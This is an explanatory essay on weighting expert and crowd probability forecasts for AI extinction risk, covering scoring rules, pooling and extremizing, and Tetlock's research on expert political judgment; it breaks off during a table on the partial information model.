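# Should expert confidence outweigh crowd averages in forecasting AI risk?

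## What it means to weight forecasts by expertise

A probability forecast is a person's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely a future event is, which others can later compare with what happened. Researchers have run large forecasting tournaments on elections, wars and economies, and have since applied the same methods to catastrophic risks, including the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) wipes out humanity. Organisers recruit both domain experts, chosen for their knowledge of the subject whatever their forecasting record, and superforecasters, who are generalists chosen for high accuracy in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics.

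*Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction (a population below 5,000) by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A government deciding how much to spend on the problem has to decide how to weight these two forecasts. If it uses only the experts' figure, it plans for a risk about eight times as large as the superforecasters' figure. If it weights the two equally, it gets 1.7% with an arithmetic mean or 1.1% with a geometric mean.

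"Trust the experts more" can mean at least four things. A government could weight people by credentials, such as degrees, publications and reputation. It could weight them by their measured accuracy on questions with known answers, or by how confident they say they are. Or it could give everyone equal weight and then extremize, which means moving the average probability further from a starting point, usually 50%. Each proposal has its own evidence, which does little to support the others. For example, showing that forecasters with good records deserve extra weight does not show that professors do.

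### Scoring a probability

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen, and likewise for other probabilities. But well-calibrated forecasts can still be unhelpful. Suppose it rains every other day. A forecaster who alternates between 100% and 0%, and is right each time, is perfectly calibrated. So is one who says 50% every day, but those forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

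The Brier score separates the two forecasters. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. *Calibeating* (2022) uses a similar pair, who score 0 and 0.25, to show that the Brier score is the sum of calibration error and refinement, which is the variation in outcomes among days that received the same forecast. Specialist knowledge ought to reduce this variation, because it lets a forecaster tell apart cases that look alike to everyone else. Overconfidence increases calibration error, and a specialist can easily be both knowledgeable and overconfident.

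Some tournaments add the squared errors on "yes" and "no", and *Deep Neural Ranking for Crowdsourced Geopolitical Event Forecasting* (2018) does the same, so scores run from 0 to 2. Someone who always forecasts 50% then scores 0.5, rather than the 0.25 they would get if only the error on "yes" were counted, so comparing results across studies can mislead.

Log odds show differences between small probabilities more clearly than percentage points do. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log odds are 0 for a probability of 50%, about 2.2 for 90%, and about −2.2 for 10%. Forecasts of 3% and 0.38% are less than three percentage points apart, but their log odds are −3.48 and −5.57, as far apart as those of 50% and 89%.

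### Combining several probabilities

Pooling turns several people's probabilities into one. With forecasts p₁ to pₙ, and weights w₁ to wₙ that add up to 1, the usual rules are:

- Mean: (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n, or w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ with weights.
- Median: the middle forecast in order of size, or halfway between the middle two.
- Weighted geometric mean of odds: pooled log odds = w₁ ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) + … + wₙ ln(pₙ/(1 − pₙ)), which one then converts back into a probability.

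Suppose three forecasters give probabilities of 0.1%, 1% and 20%. With equal weights, the mean is 7.0%, the median is 1% and the geometric mean of odds is 1.3%. If the third forecaster gets half the total weight, the mean rises to 10.3% and the geometric mean to 2.7%. The choice of rule can therefore matter more than the choice of weights. The mean depends heavily on the largest forecast. The geometric mean, by contrast, is sensitive to probabilities near zero, as *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) also points out. If the first forecast drops from 0.1% to 0.0001%, the equally weighted mean hardly changes, but the geometric mean falls from 1.3% to 0.14%.

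The right rule for pooling forecasts depends on where the forecasts came from. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives the conditions under which each rule is exact. The mean is exact when one of several alternative cases holds and nobody knows which. For example, if a claim has a 30% chance of being true on one reading of a question and 80% on the other, and the readings are equally likely, the answer is 55%. Suppose instead that two people start from the same 50% prior, see independent evidence, and each arrive at 80%. Their odds of 4 to 1 multiply to 16 to 1, so the right pooled figure is 94%, higher than either of them gave. If both had seen the same evidence, the right figure would still be 80%, which is the geometric mean of their odds expressed as a probability.

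That contrast illustrates the case for extremizing. In the notation of Tammet and colleagues, the extremized log odds are γ times the average log odds, with γ above 1, and the right γ depends on how much private evidence each person holds. AI specialists who read the same papers and talk to one another presumably hold less of it than their number suggests. Extremizing can also lower the risk estimate. The geometric mean of the odds for the two groups' medians, 3% and 0.38%, corresponds to a probability of 1.1%, and extremizing that away from 50% with γ = 1.5 gives 0.11%, lower than either median. Extremizing raises the estimate only when the starting point is below the pooled figure, as a very low base rate for extinction would be.

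### What averaging buys, and what it costs

Suppose one forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.9, another gives it 0.3, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.49, which average 0.25. The mean of their forecasts, 0.6, scores 0.16. The improvement of 0.09 equals the variance of the two forecasts, since each lies 0.3 from their mean. If the event had not happened, their scores would have averaged 0.45 and the mean forecast would have scored 0.36, the same improvement.

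This is no accident of the numbers. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) gives the short proof of an identity that Krogh and Vedelsby published in 1994. Write each person's error as the crowd's error plus that person's distance from the crowd's mean, p̄:

pⱼ − y = (p̄ − y) + (pⱼ − p̄)

Square both sides and average over everyone. The cross term vanishes, because distances from a mean add up to zero, and what remains is

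(crowd's error)² = average of the individual squared errors − variance of the forecasts.

Because variance is never negative, the mean forecast never scores worse than the forecasters do on average, and it scores strictly better whenever they disagree. This holds even if nobody knows who is right. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) describes a later generalisation to other scoring rules, including the logarithmic score.

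A crowd's median forecast, unlike its mean, can score worse than its members do on average. This matters for AI risk because the headline figures are often medians. If three people give probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 to an event that happens, their Brier scores (squared errors, so lower is better) average 0.54, while the median forecast of 0.1 scores 0.81.

Crowds tend to do consistently, if only somewhat, better than their average member. *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* found that the crowd's answer ranked at around the 65th percentile of individual answers across a wide range of questions, while even the best individuals occasionally did badly. The review *Forecasting* (2020) reports that the simple average often beats more complicated weighting schemes for estimates of quantities, but that an average of probabilities becomes more underconfident as the crowd becomes more diverse.

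The average scored 0.16, worse than the 0.01 that the forecaster who gave 0.9 scored on her own. Only someone who could have identified her beforehand as the better forecaster could have avoided that loss, and picking the other forecaster would have meant a score of 0.49. In a run of cases like this one, a person choosing between the two would have to pick the better forecaster more than 69% of the time to beat the average. Unequal weights carry a smaller version of the same risk. Putting three-quarters of the weight on the better forecaster gives 0.06, while putting it on the worse one gives 0.30.

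Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, show limits on how far pooling forecasts can replace knowing who is better informed. They consider an aggregator who combines two experts' forecasts, and measure how much her squared error can exceed that of an ideal aggregator who knows everything about the experts' evidence. If one expert is uniformly better informed and the aggregator knows how each expert's forecasts are distributed, she can tell which expert to follow and match the ideal. If the experts' evidence is independent given the true state of the world, a rule that combines log odds keeps the worst-case excess error to 0.0255. If their evidence might be related in any way, no rule can guarantee an excess below 0.25, and the aggregator can achieve that by ignoring both experts and always answering 50%. Real panels are not chosen to produce the worst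 case, so this result is too pessimistic as a prediction. But any pooling rule that does better relies on some assumption about who knows what.

### Picking the better forecaster beforehand

Credentials are the easiest sign of expertise to check. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) reports on six workshops with 123 specialists in fields such as medicine, ecology and biosecurity. Participants rated one another's expertise from 0 to 10, then answered five to ten factual questions from their field. The ratings correlated with years of experience (0.49 to 0.84), but none of their twelve correlations with accuracy, six before discussion and six after, was statistically significant. The groups had only 13 to 25 people, and in five of the six workshops the better-regarded participants tended to be more accurate after discussion, so the study may have missed a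 modest advantage. Still, the group average after discussion was about as accurate as the best-regarded person's initial answers, or more accurate.

Other studies are mostly as discouraging. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* found no link between education, publications or experience and success at predicting which research findings would replicate. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, 76 people answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef. Their title, employer and age made no clear difference, though those who had published at least once were better calibrated. Specialists may also be more confident within their own field without being more accurate. The cancer researchers in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* gave probabilities of 75% or more in 63% of forecasts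 within their expertise, compared with 51% of those outside it. Their mean Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.61 within their expertise and 0.52 outside it, though the confidence interval for the difference just includes zero.

Confidence is a better guide than credentials on some questions and a worse one than chance on others. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) paired people who never spoke to each other and used the more confident person's answer to each item. On a task of spotting the odd item in a display, those answers were correct 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better member of each pair. On perceptual questions that most people get wrong, the figures were 19.9% and 26.6%. Koriat suggests that people are more confident in answers that are widely shared, whether or not they are true. For example, if two people are asked whether Australia's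 capital is Canberra or Sydney, the more confident one is more likely to be wrong.

Training does not seem to prevent this. Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues (2022), in *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement*, found that radiologists were most confident about the mammograms they agreed on, including those the majority misdiagnosed. Nobody can yet check whether the common view among specialists about AI extinction is correct.

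Measured accuracy has the strongest support of the three. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared several predictors of forecasters' overall performance in a geopolitical tournament and found that the previous year's accuracy was the best. Forecasters whose written explanations expressed extreme confidence tended to be less accurate. *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* used data from 1,233 judges on almost 200 events to measure each judge's contribution relative to the group. A model that kept and weighted only the positive contributors beat the unweighted crowd. A simpler version, which Duke Fuqua's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* calls a "select crowd", ranks people by past performance and averages only the top forecasters' predictions.

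All of these need enough scored questions to tell skill from luck. *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (2026) cautions that such weights can be unstable when data are scarce and treats equal weights as the natural benchmark.

### A forecast nobody can score in time

Scores can do little to show which group forecasts AI extinction by 2100 more accurately. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to use the scores. If it doesn't, the result will arrive long after the decisions it could have informed, and it will hardly distinguish the groups, because both expect survival. The 3% forecast will score 0.0009 and the 0.38% forecast 0.00001. Calibration can't be measured meaningfully from this single case. With a hundred comparable and independent cases, it would start to be meaningful, because one group would expect three extinctions and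 the other fewer than one.

Existing track records do not reach that far either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the record of the superforecasters in its 2022 tournament as one over short time horizons. The organisers collected forecasts for 2024, 2030 and 2050 partly to find out whether people who are accurate early are also accurate late, which they expect to measure over the coming decades. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) adds that people may search for evidence that confirms their views as embarrassing feedback becomes a more distant prospect. If so, a forecaster who is disciplined about next year may be less disciplined about 2100.

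Any weights therefore have to come from other evidence. Candidates include accuracy on nearer questions about AI, performance on test questions from the same field, and skill at predicting what other forecasters will say, which the Forecasting Research Institute is testing as an early sign of reliability. On the first, the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025 and found experts and superforecasters equally accurate overall. Taken alone, that is a reason to weight the two groups equally, provided that skill over three years carries over to a question about the rest of the century, which nobody has been able to test yet.

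## Whether knowledge made political experts more extreme

A specialist who disagrees with everyone else may be overconfident or may know something the others don't, and the forecast alone isn't enough to tell which. As well-calibrated forecasters learn more, their forecasts should, on average, move further from the base rate (how often the event happens in comparable cases). Better-informed people will therefore often look more extreme.

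Suppose that 10 of every 100 countries will have a coup in the next decade. A forecaster who knows only this gives each country 10%. Someone who follows the news can pick out 20 countries where the frequency is 40%, leaving 80 where it is 2.5%. A specialist who studies armies can divide the group of 20 into ten where the frequency is 70% and ten where it is 10%. If each of them uses these frequencies as probabilities, all three are perfectly calibrated.

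| Forecaster | Forecasts for the 100 countries | Variance of the forecasts | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the base rate | 10% for all | 0 | 0.09 |
| Follows the news | 40% for 20, 2.5% for 80 | 0.0225 | 0.0675 |
| Studies armies | 70% for 10, 10% for 10, 2.5% for 80 | 0.0405 | 0.0495 |

The last two columns add up to 0.09 in every row. That is the variance of the outcomes (0.1 × 0.9), and the sum follows from the law of total variance:

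Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | I]) + E[Var(Y | I)]

Here Y is the outcome (1 or 0), I is what the forecaster knows, and E[Y | I], the expected outcome given that knowledge, is the calibrated forecast. The first term on the right is the variance of the forecasts. The second is the remaining uncertainty, which is also the Brier score a calibrated forecaster can expect. Since the left side is fixed, knowledge that lowers the expected Brier score must raise the variance of the forecasts by the same amount.

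Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, use this relationship to explain why one should measure extremity from the base rate rather than 50%. If it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%, the forecasters have presumably seen signs of rain. Extremizing that average therefore means moving it up, even though it is closer to 0% than to 100%.

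The argument holds only on average. For ten countries, the army specialist's forecast is back at the base rate, because she knows they are safer than they look to the news reader. Knowledge should raise some forecasts and lower others, leaving their average at the base rate. Specialists who gave higher probabilities of disaster than other forecasters on every question would therefore need a different justification.

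Someone without the news reader's knowledge could also copy her pattern by giving 40% to 20 countries picked at random and 2.5% to the rest. These forecasts would have the same variance as hers, but their expected Brier score would be 0.1125, worse than saying 10% every time. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) points out that real forecasters' predictions vary partly because of what they know and partly because of error.

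### Twenty years of political forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years collecting forecasts from political experts and published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. The 284 participants averaged more than 12 years of experience in their specialties, according to *The peculiar blindness of experts* (2019). They included economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists.

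According to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a typical question offered three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and participants rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports a total of about 29,000 predictions. *The peculiar blindness of experts* reports 82,361 probability estimates, or roughly three for each prediction.

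Tetlock compared the experts with several benchmarks. The least demanding was a "chimp" that gives each of the three outcomes the same probability, and the average expert barely beat it. Dan Gardner and Tetlock write in an essay for Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011) that the average expert did slightly worse than a simple rule that predicts more of the same. Formal statistical models beat everyone. Berkeley undergraduates did far worse than the experts, a result that Collins notes is rarely mentioned in commentary on the book.

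The most direct test of expertise is to compare specialists with "dilettantes", professionals who were forecasting outside their own field. LeCompte's *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review, reports that the two groups were about equally accurate, but that specialists overestimated the chances of rare events and of change by more than dilettantes did. In this study, specialist knowledge seems to have made forecasts more extreme without making them better. Gardner and Tetlock suggest that attentive readers of a good newspaper or magazine already have most of the knowledge that helps with political forecasting, and that a PhD adds very little.

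Critics and Tetlock have since qualified these results. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Collins cites, argues that the chimp benefited because the questions were hard and the options were all sensible. Had the options included absurd ones, such as GDP growth of a million per cent, experts would have ruled them out and the chimp would not have. This defends experts well against the comparison with the chimp, but it doesn't explain why specialists failed to beat other professionals, who would also have ruled out the absurd options.

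Motivation may explain some of it. Tetlock had to promise wary professionals anonymity to get them to take part, and they were not competing publicly, unlike in the later tournaments where superforecasters built their reputations. The experts probably gave many of their answers without much thought. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) complain that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts did, and stress that the book never showed that they were no better than dart-throwing chimps.

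### One big idea or many

Style of thinking was the best predictor of which experts did much better than others. In the book's opening chapter, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, Tetlock borrows two labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" know one big thing, work within one tradition and apply its formulas to messy problems. "Foxes" know many little things, draw on several traditions and accept ambiguity and contradiction.

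Hedgehogs were far more likely to call an outcome certain or impossible, and as a group they did clearly worse than random guessing. Foxes beat random guessing and sometimes beat the rule of predicting more of the same, though not by much. Gardner and Tetlock report that neither ideology nor qualifications nor access to classified information distinguished the better forecasters from the worse ones.

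Extra knowledge seems to have harmed hedgehogs in particular. LeCompte reports that their long-range forecasts inside their own specialties were notably weak, and suggests that they became less flexible the more they knew. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues report that experts with a high "need for closure", a dislike of open questions that was typical of hedgehogs, were especially likely to exaggerate how far they beat chance on long-range questions in their own field. Foxes outperformed hedgehogs at short and long range, both inside and outside their specialties.

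How hedgehogs treated new evidence helps explain this. When events contradicted their forecasts, hedgehogs updated their beliefs by 19% of the amount required by Bayes' theorem (the rule for updating probabilities on evidence), and foxes by 59%. When events matched their forecasts, hedgehogs updated by 80% of the required amount and foxes by 60%.

A made-up case shows how much this asymmetry can matter. Suppose a hedgehog and a fox both start at 50% on some theory, and that the percentages above apply to log odds. They see ten events that should double the odds on the theory and ten that should halve them. The evidence cancels out, so both should finish at 50%, but the fox finishes at 52% and the hedgehog at 99%. The hedgehog has learned a good deal about the subject and is now almost certain of a theory the evidence doesn't support.

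Tetlock tested several of the hedgehogs' defenses by changing how he scored forecasts. He gave extra credit for bold forecasts that came true, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions, and gave partial credit for near misses. Hedgehogs caught up with foxes only when the credit for near misses was implausibly generous.

Averaging closed the gap between hedgehogs and foxes. According to Collins, the average of the foxes' forecasts beat about 70% of individual foxes, while the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts beat 95% of individual hedgehogs and was about as accurate as the foxes' average. Averaging helps more when forecasts differ more, and the hedgehogs' forecasts differed a great deal because optimists and pessimists made large errors in opposite directions. Neither a panel of hedgehogs who all believed in the same big idea nor a panel of AI specialists who had all come to the field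 because of the same arguments would get this benefit.

### More information, more confidence

Tetlock compared people who already differed in knowledge, and they may have differed in other ways too. Experiments can isolate the effect of information by giving the same person more of it, or by giving it to randomly chosen people.

The psychologist Stuart Oskamp ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 1965. He gave 32 people, including practising clinical psychologists, a patient's case history in four instalments. After each instalment they answered the same multiple-choice questions about the patient and said how confident they were. Each question had five options, so guessing would have scored about 20%. From the first instalment to the last, their accuracy rose from 26% to 28%, while their average confidence rose from 33% to 53%.

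Paul Slovic found much the same in a 1973 study of professional horse-race handicappers, which Collins describes in *Additional information*. The handicappers chose facts from a list of 88 and predicted the winners of ten-horse races using first 5 of them, then 10, 20 and 40. With 5 facts, they picked 17% of the winners and expected to pick 19%, so they were well calibrated. With 40, they still picked 17% but expected to pick more than 30%.

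In both experiments, people became more extreme, as a calibrated forecaster would after learning something useful, but they treated all the information as useful when most of it wasn't. In *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008) also found across three studies that confidence rose more than accuracy. They suggest that people don't allow for the limits on how much information they can use effectively.

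Extra information can even make forecasts worse. In *The illusion of knowledge*, Hall, Ariss and Todorov (2007) asked people to predict the results of professional basketball games. Everyone saw the teams' win records and the halftime score, and half the participants also saw the teams' names. Knowing the names made participants less accurate, because they relied less on the statistics and tended to favour familiar teams against the odds. It also made basketball fans more confident, and the fans believed it improved their predictions. In a final experiment with real bets, fans who knew the names earned less money.

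The names let fans use what they knew about each team, so they relied less on the halftime score, which was more useful. Kelly (2015), in *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse*, found a related effect across 19 experiments in which 10,895 people made 415,960 predictions about 724 professional games. People who also predicted details, such as how many hits each baseball team would get, were worse at predicting the winner.

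*Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* (Hong, Son and Kim, 2026) adapted Oskamp's design to test how the amount of background knowledge matters. In the study, 86 undergraduates diagnosed hypothetical patients, whose symptoms appeared in three stages. One group had no help, another studied a sheet of diseases and symptoms for five minutes beforehand, and a third could consult the sheet throughout. The table gives the average gap between confidence and accuracy in the first experiment, in percentage points.

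| Stage | No help | Five minutes' study | Sheet at hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 26 | 6 |
| 2 | 14 | 36 | 8 |
| 3 | 23 | 37 | 3 |

The students who had studied for five minutes were also about nine points less accurate than either of the other groups. In a second experiment, students could choose whether to see more symptoms, and that difference in accuracy disappeared. But the five-minute group asked to see more symptoms after 42% of their first diagnoses, compared with 60% in the other groups.

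Overconfidence did not rise significantly from stage to stage, and the students with the most knowledge available were the best calibrated, which complicates the lesson from Oskamp. Having a reference sheet is hardly expertise, but the result fits the view that shallow knowledge is more dangerous than deep knowledge.

Information does not always raise confidence. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, participants with half the relevant information were more confident in their recommendations than those with all of it (0.71 compared with 0.65). When some of the participants with half the information then received the rest, their confidence fell to 0.67. These experiments show that information can inflate confidence, but most participants were students, sports fans or other members of the public, so the results are weaker evidence of how often this happens among specialists.

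### Explaining and imagining

One possible cause is that people overrate how well they understand things. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices, write out step by step how the devices work, and then rate their understanding again. The second ratings were lower. Psychologists call the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth.

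*Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports three preregistered experiments (the researchers recorded their plans in advance) in which trying to explain one thing, such as how a zipper works, led people to claim less knowledge of something unrelated, such as how snow forms. Trying to explain something therefore seems to do more than show people the gaps in their knowledge of that topic.

If extreme opinions depend on this illusion, asking people to explain a public policy should moderate their views of it. Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*. People who explained in detail how a policy would work ended up with more moderate views of it, while people who listed their reasons for supporting or opposing it did not.

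Other researchers have failed to reproduce this. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, reran the experiment comparing explanations with reasons on groups of 306 and 405 people, and another of the original experiments on 343. None of the key effects was statistically significant. FORRT's online record of replications also lists a 2023 study by Walker and colleagues that found the opposite effect, with people who spelled out their understanding of a policy taking more extreme positions. People do seem to overrate their understanding, but there is no good reason to expect specialists who explain a forecast step by step to move closer to the crowd.

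Tetlock's scenario exercises suggest that considering detailed scenarios may lead experts to assign probabilities that are too high. Around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence, he asked some of his experts how likely Canada was to break up. He then asked for the probabilities of many detailed scenarios, which combined separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and degrees of acrimony. The probabilities should have added up to 1 both times. They did for the simple question, but Collins reports an average total of 1.58 for the detailed scenarios. The total for the foxes, who were otherwise the better forecasters, was 2.09. LeCompte adds that imagining a scenario made it seem more likely to specialists than to dilettantes, and that the effect was larger for scenarios of change than for scenarios in which things stayed the same.

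Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 100% doesn't solve the problem. Suppose someone gives the breakup of Canada a 10% chance, then thinks of six ways it could happen and gives each of them 10%. If she still gives Canada's survival 90%, her total is 150%, and rescaling leaves the chance of a breakup at 40%. When Tetlock had the experts correct their totals, hedgehogs tended to return to their original forecasts. Foxes moved theirs towards the scenarios they had imagined, and their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level.

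This is a reason for caution about specialists in any kind of catastrophe, including one caused by AI, because they have usually thought about many more ways it could happen than ways it could fail to happen. Choosing open-minded specialists would not remove the problem, since foxes were the most susceptible.

Thinking in detail can also correct a forecast that is too low. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues describe a well-replicated tendency to underestimate how risk accumulates over time. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% each year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one war in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4%. Someone who averages the yearly figures will say 1%. A specialist who has worked through the period year by year may therefore be right to give a much higher figure than a generalist who has not.

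### When extreme forecasts are justified

Scoring many forecasts by the same specialists in the same field is the way to tell whether their extreme forecasts are justified. The scores can show both how much the specialists know and how much they overrate their knowledge. This applies equally to AI researchers who have thought more about extinction than their colleagues have.

The news reader in the coup example gave 20 countries a 40% chance of a coup and the other 80 a 2.5% chance. Suppose coups actually happen in 25% of the first group and 6.25% of the second. She has real knowledge, since the first group is four times as risky as the second. But her forecasts are twice as far from the 10% base rate as they should be, and her Brier score is 0.09, the same as if she had said 10% for every country. If she exaggerated any more, she would score worse than if she ignored what she knew and forecast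 the base rate. Halving the distance between each forecast and the base rate would improve her score to 0.084.

So specialists can know more than generalists and still give worse forecasts. Someone who has the specialists' past scores can correct for this by moving their forecasts towards the base rate, while keeping the benefit of what they know. Without those scores, anyone making the correction has to guess how far to move the forecasts, and may lose useful information by moving them too far.

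Specialists can learn to match their confidence to their accuracy, as weather forecasters do. Weather forecasters make explicit predictions and soon find out what happened, and Gardner and Tetlock rank them, along with professional bridge players, among the best-calibrated professionals anyone has studied. They also learn from this feedback how far ahead they can predict. Their forecasts are good for the next few days, but beyond a week, Gardner and Tetlock write, one might as well flip a coin. Most of Tetlock's political experts had no comparable practice.

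Specialists sometimes forecast well over long periods too. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked experts and generalists for the probability that various countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in 2022 and found that specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders.

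*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* measures the specialists' advantage by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen country that acquired the weapons than to one that did not, so guessing scores 0.5. On the 25-year questions, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89, a wider gap than on shorter-range questions. This is some of the best evidence that expertise can deserve extra weight on distant questions.

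Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues acknowledge that the study has limits. The samples were small, the forecasters had little time, and anyone with a relevant postgraduate education who saw the topic as central to their work counted as an expert. The result also depends on luck. The specialists' lead would have been larger if Iran had built a bomb before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

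The AUC also measures only whether forecasters rank cases in the right order. A specialist who doubled all her probabilities would keep the same AUC, however many false alarms she raised. For a single event, such as human extinction from AI, forecasters have no cases to rank, so only the probability they assign matters.

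## Pushing averages towards certainty in geopolitical tournaments

Specialists' individual forecasts often lie further from the base rate than their knowledge justifies, but the average of a group's forecasts usually lies too close to it. Researchers have often made these averages more accurate by extremizing them, which means moving them further from the base rate. Most of the evidence comes from forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community funded from 2011 to 2015.

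### The Good Judgment Project

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, ran the tournaments. Five university teams competed to give the most accurate daily probabilities for political and economic events. Schoemaker and Tetlock (2016), in *Superforecasting*, report that more than 25,000 forecasters made well over a million predictions on questions such as whether Greece would leave the eurozone. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project.

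IARPA posed 100 to 150 questions a year. According to *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2016), the project paid forecasters $150 for taking part, regardless of accuracy, and showed the 20 best Brier scores on leader boards. Forecasters could change their answers while a question was open. If they didn't, the project's researchers treated their latest forecast as their current belief.

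The project also ran experiments on its forecasters, which Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, describe. It randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, and to receive training in probabilistic reasoning or not. Superforecasters had to earn their place. At the end of each year the project picked the most accurate 2% of forecasters and put them together in elite teams for the next year. (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar give the figure as 1%.)

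*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) found that superforecasters' scores did not slip back towards the average in either of two successive years, across hundreds of questions. They should have slipped if the forecasters had only been lucky. The Good Judgment Project won the tournament and beat the simple average of the crowd. Tetlock and colleagues credit its training, teams, prediction markets, selection of superforecasters and methods of pooling forecasts.

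IARPA wanted to measure forecasting skill that depended as little as possible on specialised knowledge, so it asked about topics as varied as bond yields, Ebola and Arctic sea ice. The results are therefore good evidence about how to pick forecasters and pool their answers, but weak evidence about whether a generalist with a good record beats a specialist in the specialist's own field.

### The extremizing formula

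The usual method multiplies the average of the forecasters' log odds by a factor *a* greater than 1. An average equivalent to 70% becomes 78% if *a* is 1.5, and 84% if *a* is 2. An average of 30% becomes 22% or 16%, and an average of 50% does not change.

*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested a formula of this kind on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts. It was more accurate than several widely used ways of pooling forecasts. But the data put the best factor anywhere between 1.16 and 3.92. A factor of 1.16 turns an average of 70% into 73%, while a factor of 3.92 turns it into 97%, so the study supports extremizing much more firmly than any particular amount of it.

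### Why averages are too cautious

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains that random error near the ends of the probability scale is one reason average forecasts are too close to 50%. Suppose the evidence supports 95%, and two people misjudge it by 1.5 on the log odds scale, one in each direction. One says 98.8% and the other says 80.9%. There is more room for error below 95% than above it, so the mean is only 90%.

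The mean of their log odds still corresponds to exactly 95%, and the median of a large group with errors like these would also be about 95%. Both ways of pooling forecasts already avoid this problem, so anyone who uses them needs another reason to extremize.

The other reason is that each forecaster may hold only part of the evidence. If two people start at 50%, see independent evidence and each arrive at 70%, multiplying their odds gives 84%, the same as extremizing their average with a factor of 2. If they had both read the same report, the pooled forecast would stay at 70% and the correct factor would be 1. Both cases produce the same two forecasts, so the person pooling them can't tell from the forecasts alone which factor to use.

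Averaging loses information even when every forecaster is perfectly calibrated. Suppose two people forecast whether two tosses of a fair coin will both be heads. One sees only the first toss and the other sees only the second. Each is perfectly calibrated, saying 50% after seeing heads and 0% after seeing tails. But if their average is 50%, both have seen heads and the event is certain, and if it is 25%, one of them has seen tails and the event is impossible.

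Satopää and Ungar prove in general that if calibrated forecasters sometimes disagree, any weighted average that gives weight to more than one of them is underconfident. They also show that adjusting the weights can't fix this, because the best possible pooled forecast varies from question to question at least as much as the most variable forecaster's, while a weighted average never varies more than that.

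### How much evidence forecasters share

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar's partial information model turns this argument into a formula for the factor. They imagine a pool of facts that together settle whether the event happens. Each of N forecasters sees a fraction δ of the pool, and any two of them have a proportion λ of what they see in common. If the event starts at 50%, the factor is

a = k√(1 − δ) / √(1 − kδ), where k = N / (1 + (N − 1)λ)

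One can read k as the number of forecasters with entirely separate evidence that the group is worth. It equals N if they share nothing and 1 if they share everything. (The factor applies to probits, a transformation of probabilities that behaves much like log odds.) For two people who each see 30% of the facts and each say 70%, the formula gives:

| Evidence in common | Factor | Pooled forecast |
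|---|---|---|
| None | 2.65 | 92% |
| Half | 1.44 | 77% |
| All | 1 | 70% |

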